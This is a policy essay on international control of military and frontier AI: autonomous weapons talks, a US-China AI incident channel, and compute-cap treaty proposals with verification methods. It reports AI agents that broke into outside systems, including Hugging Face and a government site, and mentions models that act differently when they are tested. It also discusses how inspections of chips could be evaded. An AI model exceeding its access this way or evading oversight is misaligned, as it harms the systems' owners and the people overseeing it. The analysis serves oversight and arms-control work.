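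Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. By their Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

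That majority gave up its proposal a few words at a time, over successive drafts that Løvold (2026) records in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Stage of the conference | What the members would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
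| Friday night | Work towards an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. Under the final text, a group of experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether it should be legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its disappointment seems justified, because Russia and the United States can each veto a binding protocol again in two years.

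Russia says that the existing laws of war govern autonomous weapons, and that any new text must respect states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution that looked ahead to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Both countries voted against it. They also opposed a milder resolution on military AI in general, which mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva.

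China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution. It has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its definition is very narrow. In a 2022 paper, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates with no human intervention, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and learns to act in ways that humans did not expect. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban using this definition would barely restrict China.

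The UN General Assembly did not take up military AI until 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. By then, the Netherlands and South Korea had started a series of summits outside the UN called REAIM ("Responsible AI in the Military Domain"). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul the following year, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Nine months later, their leaders apparently agreed in private on human involvement, so the two governments may prefer to settle such matters with each other.

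### The Pentagon's rules and its dispute with Anthropic

American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The appropriate level can vary from weapon to weapon, so the directive could permit a drone that chooses its own targets if a commander has used enough judgment in deciding where and when to send it.

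Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, sought a firmer limit, asking the government for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has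 asked the full court to rehear the case.

A government can refuse a supplier's conditions and still want humans to control its weapons. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, and that a contractor should not have a veto. Still, the dispute is a poor sign for any verified agreement, because if the US government will not accept a limit on autonomous weapons from an American company, it is very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors verify its compliance with one.

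### How a software change can remove the human

A drone might have a camera, software that recognises tanks and a radio link to an operator. Its program opens fire only when the software has recognised a tank and the operator has approved the attack. If an engineer removes the approval requirement from the program, the drone becomes autonomous but looks the same. An army could send this change to thousands of drones the night after an inspection.

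The army would also have a good reason to make the change, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use jamming heavily, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is far more useful in those conditions. A government that had kept its promise through years of peace might therefore drop it in the first week of a war.

Even when a human approves each attack, the review may be cursory. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed this and said its analysts examined targets independently. Outside inspectors would struggle to determine which account is true, because a human approves the target in both.

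Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) proposed a partial remedy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Each weapon would record the operator's command and the data behind every attack, and its owner would compute a short digital fingerprint of the record. If another state questioned an attack, investigators could ask for the record and compare it with the fingerprint, which would not match if anyone had altered the record. The owner could keep its military secrets until a dispute arose. But the fingerprint would not help investigators examine an attack that the owner had never recorded, and a country at war might refuse to hand anything over.

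In the numerical model of an arms agreement, restraint lasts only if the other side detects cheating soon enough or if a country gains no more by cheating than by keeping its promise (T ≤ R). The second condition probably holds for nuclear launch, because a government that lets a machine start a nuclear war gains very little and gives up control over its own survival. The main exception is a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. For drones on a battlefield full of jamming, a country clearly gains more by cheating. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is therefore easy to believe, but it changes little. Keeping humans in control of drones would change a great deal, but governments would find it hard to trust each other's promises to do so.

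### Limits that work without inspectors

Some scholars are more hopeful about limits that nobody can fully verify. Matthijs Maas (2019) argues in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* that nuclear history is more encouraging than many people assume. Norms slowed the spread of nuclear weapons once governments built those norms into institutions, and organised communities of experts helped bring about agreements.

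In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare past attempts to restrict many kinds of weapon. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably not feasible, but that limits on specific uses may be. In their account, restrictions work only if governments consider a weapon more horrible or destabilising than useful. They are more likely to work when the rule is simple and clear and few countries need to agree. Each country also needs some way to see what the others are doing, though not always through formal inspections.

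The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers supports this view. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no provision for inspections, but armed forces have largely kept to the ban. They had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, and many soldiers found deliberate blinding repellent.

Landmines are a less comforting example. More than 160 countries joined a 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The norm spread well beyond the treaty's members, and for years few governments used mines. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided that they might need them. By the time of the December 2025 votes, the United Nations noted reports that several members intended to leave the treaty. Autonomous drones are more like mines than like blinding lasers, because armies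 under threat find both drones and mines very useful.

Maas also concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. Maas expects many military AI systems to have "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce however careful their operators are. A person supervising software that acts in milliseconds may be blamed for a mistake they had no chance to prevent.

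These arguments favour rules about equipment that others can observe and that armed forces can do without. One candidate is a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that patrol for hours or days, where a software fault or a broken radio link could leave a warhead beyond human control. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone it has been developing. The United States and China would probably lose much less. But the US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber so that it could one day fly without a crew, and satellite images cannot show whether anyone is in the cockpit.

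## The US-China dialogue and incident channel for AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It does not limit what either country may build. Its precedents are Cold War agreements that helped the superpowers explain an accident or a test before the other side mistook it for an attack.

### Hotlines, naval rules and launch notices

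During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The hotline agreement of June 1963 created a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, which operators tested every hour. It carried text instead of voice, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. The two governments first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

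A less famous agreement from 1971 is closer to what the United States and China now want for AI. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required captains to keep their distance, banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required advance notice of dangerous exercises. Naval officers from the two countries met almost every year to review recent incidents. Serious incidents became less common, although the two navies kept following each other.

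The 1988 launch notification agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up under a 1987 agreement. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes the centers as a secure, round-the-clock link that also carries messages about arms control treaties.

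Like promises of human control, such measures are easier to accept than limits because governments don't have to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Each government also decides what to reveal, and it gains little by cheating, since it does not want its own accident to start a war. Most violations are easy to notice. Satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch, and a captain can see a gun pointing at the ship.

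### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but crisis calls have often failed. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land in China. For hours, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to the American defence secretary. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

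One explanation is that Chinese officials cannot say anything until the leadership has decided its position, which takes longest in a crisis. Another is that China does not want to make American patrols near its coast safer, because it wants them to stop. China has been more willing to send routine notices. It has exchanged launch notifications with Russia under an agreement signed in 2009, and it gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in 2024. An AI channel would therefore probably work better if duty officers exchanged standard messages every week than if it depended on a minister answering the phone. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

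### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The two governments did agree to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

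Those talks began in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Bessent and the US trade representative met Vice-Premier He Lifeng (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in Geneva. Trade negotiators have better access to their leaders at the moment, but a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks too.

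Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later and produced the agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. The two governments planned another exchange for November, but they had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Two days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen during a regional economic summit. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials since, so the November exchange may have been the leaders' conversation, or may not have taken place.

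After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The only specific commitment reported is a promise to involve humans in military decisions, which Bessent described. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress the technology, so the guardrails are unlikely to limit what American companies may develop.

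### One agreement in two versions

The governments published separate accounts of the September agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
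| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China kept writing "AI". The difference probably does not matter yet, but it could in a binding text. A government that wanted to avoid disclosing an incident could argue that the model involved was not a superintelligence in the usual sense.

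Neither version defines an incident. Stan (2026) notes this about the American text in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The 1988 agreement, by contrast, specifies which launches require notice, how far in advance, and what details the notice must include.

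In early November Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. He also expected the talks to cover safety checks on advanced models before their release. China's public summary of the agenda did not mention these checks.

### What each government wants

Both governments fear losing the AI race, and each has suspected that calls for restraint were a trick to help the other. In September the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that this would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump called the fears behind such proposals a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media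 dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to keep the United States ahead. Both governments softened their language within weeks.

Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were in the lead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The American lead has been shrinking. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in the year, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent by October. If Bessent is right about American motives, Washington may become less willing to talk. But a narrower gap would make it easier to exchange equal concessions.

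The two countries can more easily share a fear of accidents. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. An incident channel might not have helped, because the Americans did not know their AI had made a mistake. To use the channel, they would have had to ask China about the cargo, which would have warned it that they were about to act.

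Criminals and terrorists could use AI against either country, and Xi told Trump that the two should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Cooperation would be most useful if the two governments told each other which attacks their models could help with, but this would also reveal each country's weaknesses. Chow's article quotes former American officials who favour the talks partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials may well see this as a reason to say little.

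Chip export controls are an obvious subject for a bargain, since they already restrict the compute available to China. The American trade representative said the leaders did not discuss them in May. Washington had allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total. Very few had arrived by July, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, perhaps to protect China's own chipmakers. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States announced further restrictions on advanced chips. When the United States imposes such controls while proposing safety talks, it can easily seem to Beijing to want restraint only from China.

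The two governments also disagree about who should make rules for AI. A Chinese spokesman, asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough, said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and it presents itself as a champion of developing countries that want access to the technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The bilateral channel suits both governments for now because neither has to accept the other's view of the UN.

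Companies have unusual influence over the US-China dialogue on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple were expected at Trump's state dinner for Xi, and Nvidia loses sales whenever the US tightens its chip controls. Al-Sayed points out that the US regulates AI developers so lightly that officials may not know when a model has caused an incident.

### An escaped agent in a foreign company's systems

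Several American models broke into outside computer systems in 2026. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic described four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

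Suppose a similar error lets an American company's agent into the computers of a firm that runs a container port in Shanghai, and the agent copies passwords to complete its task. Several people would have to relay a warning.

| Step | What the sender would disclose | Why the sender might stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tells the US government | When the agent escaped, where it went and what it copied | Lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation |
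| Washington tells Beijing | That the break-in was an accident, which addresses it came from and whether it has stopped | Embarrassment, and clues to what the model can do |
| Beijing tells the port company | How to find and remove whatever the agent left behind | A wish to study the agent first |
| Washington sends a fuller report | How the agent got in, and what happened to the passwords | The same flaw may exist in American ports |

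The first step may be the slowest. Al-Sayed notes that some of this year's break-ins became public only months later, and some only because the companies reported them. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident to the authorities within an hour. The Chinese government could therefore learn that an American program was inside a Chinese port's computer systems before anyone in the US government knew.

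The timing of the warning would also affect whether China believed it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 break-ins from American networks are accidents and 80 are espionage. If Washington waits until China complains, it has reason to claim an accident every time, so China should still put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent. A warning sent before China notices the break-in would be much more convincing, because a spy agency would rarely expose an operation that was still secret.

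However, a government that expects to escape discovery has little reason to send the early warning. If Washington thinks China has a 20 per cent chance of tracing an unreported break-in, staying silent is less damaging on average unless being caught would do more than five times as much damage as admitting it. Washington might also worry that admitting one accident would lead China to blame it for every later intrusion. China would face the same temptation if one of its models escaped.

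After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. But Sweden could detect the fallout for itself, whereas an AI agent that copied some passwords and left might never be noticed.

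An incident involving military systems could leave governments only minutes to explain what happened. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI because one country might mistake the other's automatic defensive response to an intrusion for an attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report, explains that the first message could simply say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Such a message would reveal little, but officials would need authority to send it before they had all the facts.

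Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with "selective sharing". The two sides would first discuss incidents that are already public and gradually add more information. This would avoid a long negotiation over what each must disclose. It would also let officials practice before a serious incident, but it would leave out the secret cases in which a warning would be most useful.

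### Whether channels lead to treaties

Several Cold War channels came shortly before treaties. The superpowers agreed on the test ban five weeks after the hotline, signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty the day after the naval agreement, and signed the INF Treaty three months after the agreement on risk reduction centres. The timing alone does not show that one led to the other, since an improvement in relations could have produced both. The centres provide the best evidence of a practical link, because they carried the notifications that the INF Treaty and later agreements required.

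An AI channel could similarly produce information that negotiators lack. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said in October that arms control was not yet suitable for AI, partly because the necessary data did not exist. He also thought the two countries saw the risks differently. A few years of incident reports could show both governments which failures are common and which safeguards work. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that experts could meanwhile compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Any later limit would probably depend on such tests.

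The experience of India and Pakistan is a reason not to expect too much from a dialogue and incident channel. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, and since 2005 they have had an agreement to announce ballistic missile tests, but they have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. The United States and China haven't either, despite having had a leaders' hotline for nearly three decades.

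A channel can also replace limits by giving leaders something to announce. In September, when executives and politicians were calling for AI development to slow down, Trump and Xi could respond with an agreement that required no company to change its plans. Al-Sayed argues that copying the nuclear centres would be pointless without regulation that holds AI companies accountable, and worries that a channel between governments would distract from the developers' own failures.

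For now, the channel seems more likely to replace limits than to lead to them. Trump opposes strong regulation, and Kratsios has ruled out anything resembling global governance. That could change if each government required its own developers to report break-ins within hours, which it could do without the other's consent. Washington and Beijing would then have reports to send through the channel, and their officials would know enough about the failures to discuss preventing them.

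## Proposals for a verified limit on frontier AI

The incident channel doesn't limit what AI the United States and China can build, but two American research groups have written detailed plans for an agreement that would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to stop frontier AI from advancing, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's plan would let it advance slowly under joint supervision. Neither government has adopted either plan.

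### A treaty that caps training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's plan as a draft treaty with commentary. They mainly fear that developers will lose control of a superintelligence and that it will kill everyone. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt, and that governments worried only about war, terrorism or unemployment could support one too. A country that stopped alone would gain little. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the treaty would eventually have to cover every country.

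The draft limits how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, developers may use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

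Developers have already passed these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap. People could keep using existing models, partly because many models' files are already public and nobody could recall them. Developers could also apply for exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods achieve more with the same amount of computation every year.

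For the same reason, they would ban research into better ways of training general models. They dislike this part of their plan but consider it necessary. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors might also discover banned research when a developer asked to use an unfamiliar method.

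The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Other countries would join the treaty, and some might join the council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants. The council could act only by consensus, so if the two governments disagreed about a change to the rules, the existing cap would normally stay in place.

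### Plan A and its moving ceiling

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tells a year-by-year story in which governments handle AI well. The group calls this course Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

In the timetable Gan summarises, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Until the pause, both raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. Companies still train and sell models, but in data centres that the other country can audit. During the pause, AI systems as able as top researchers work on making superintelligence safe.

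Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains why each side might sign. American leaders see AI slipping out of control but are afraid to slow down while China continues. Chinese leaders share some of these fears and are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. The second Chinese motive weakens as Chinese models catch up, although the United States would then give up a smaller lead.

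Other countries that have major AI programmes or help make chips would join later. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each government would regulate its own companies and could check on the others. Phones and laptops would stay unregulated. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that nobody could cheaply combine hundreds of ordinary chips to replace one AI chip, because ordinary chips lose too much time exchanging data and have too little memory.

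*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for making joint decisions. This matters more for Plan A than for MIRI's draft, because the two governments would have to agree each time Plan A's ceiling moved. A government that thought the other was benefiting more could refuse the next increase until it got something in return. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has since suggested that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would give both countries a working set of rules to discuss, but American companies would bear the burden before China had promised anything.

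### How inspectors would check the limit

Both plans focus on chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

Verification would begin with countries declaring their chips. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would submit a list of each chip's location, type and serial number, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had seen them destroyed, because a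 country could otherwise write off working chips as scrap and hide them.

Investigators would then look for chips missing from the lists. They could compare the number of chips factories had made with the number governments had declared, and use sales records to trace the difference. Electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees would help. The AI Futures Project thinks such a search could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but no government has tried one on this scale.

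At the declared sites, inspectors would count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras, much as they do at nuclear plants. They might also be able to check the location of future chips remotely. A computer at a known place would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answered within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 km. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip seem to be somewhere it was not.

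The hardest task is finding out what the chips did. The operator would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample in a data centre that both sides trusted. If 1 per cent of the records were false, rerunning 500 jobs would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record. But an operator could leave a job out of the record, so inspectors would also need power meters or similar sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done in total.

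Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s, which can do 3 million chip-days of work in a month, and inspectors can account for all but 1 per cent of it. The unexplained 30,000 chip-days would be just enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, if the chips worked at 40 per cent of their top speed. Inspectors have the same difficulty at large plutonium plants. At 30,000 unexplained chip-days a month, a run a thousand times larger would take about 80 years, so this accounting works much better for a high cap than for a low one.

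*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only the size of training runs, or the share of computing work that is training, will not be enough. This matters most if a cheater could gain a strategic advantage. Inspectors would then want to know which model and which program had been running.

Finally, governments could rely on insiders to report violations. A large secret project needs engineers, builders and managers, any of whom might talk. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. In a police state, each employee's chance would be lower, and the chances would not be independent. The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat had a large staff, but it ran for about fifteen years before a senior scientist defected.

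### Which methods exist today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible verification methods into six layers, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. If fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Keep a trustworthy record of what each chip did | Simple versions are common, but a government could probably defeat them |
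| Taps on the network | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to design, build and attack-test suitable devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Show whether the declared work adds up to all the work done | The methods of analysis have unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect employees who report cheating | Available now, with uncertain results |
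| Interviews with staff | Reveal contradictions between employees' accounts | Available now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Find hidden sites, chips and plans | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

Scher and Thiergart came to much the same conclusion in an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres at once, while the great majority of the other methods needed years of research. They hoped that access could make up for missing technology, since an inspector who can walk through a building and question the staff has less need of a perfect sensor. Among the devices, they thought a secure processor attached to each AI chip was especially promising, because engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing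 chips.

Progress since then seems to have been slow. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman also rejects the claim that the plan needs no trust, because each government would have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Friedman is right, but the INF and START treaties required the same trust, and they worked for years because each side could check most of these things for itself.

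Money is a smaller obstacle. The AI Futures Project estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

### What a hidden training site would need

The size of a secret site depends on what its owner wants to train. The table below is based on H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed. Each costs about 31,000 dollars and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is at the limit in MIRI's draft, and one of 10^27 FLOP is roughly frontier scale.

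| Hidden chips | Cost of chips | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 22 kW | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 MW | 7 hours | 10 months |

A government could hide 1,000 chips quite easily. They would fit in an ordinary industrial building and use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. A site with 100,000 chips would need its own substation and a great deal of cooling, and its waste heat might show up in infrared satellite images. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Even at that pace, building the site and completing a 10^27 run would take more than a year, and other governments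 could discover the site during that time.

Satellites and electricity records can therefore help enforce a cap near the present frontier, but not one as low as MIRI's. To enforce the lower cap, inspectors would have to know where almost every AI chip is.

The two plans differ over how much a few missing chips matter. The AI Futures Project looks mainly at the share of the world's computing power that is hidden. In its scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and a secret programme might have 500,000. It calculates that the secret programme would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead, because the open projects would have hundreds of times as much compute. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. At the speeds in the table, 500,000 H100s could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in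 about two months.

Which view is right depends on the threat. A country trying to overtake its rival needs to match the rival's compute, so a small hidden stock of chips is less useful when declared stocks are large. But if the fear is that someone will build an AI nobody can control, a hidden stock is just as dangerous however many chips everyone else has.

### The case that inspectors could cope

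In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who also led the work on the six layers, studied how verification had worked in three types of nuclear agreement. Baker concluded that, for AI that requires thousands of specialised chips, governments could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors had successfully managed.

Baker's conclusion depended on researchers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. It also depended on governments setting up an incomplete inspection system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted to. Gan notes that Baker also stressed fast detection and rules that change with the technology.

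Nuclear history gives some support to the second preparation. IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s, but the agency already had trained staff and agreements with most countries, so it could strengthen its inspections within a few years. However, nuclear arms control did not have to catch every cheater, because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between the superpowers. A single hidden training run might change it, if superintelligence is as powerful as some people expect.

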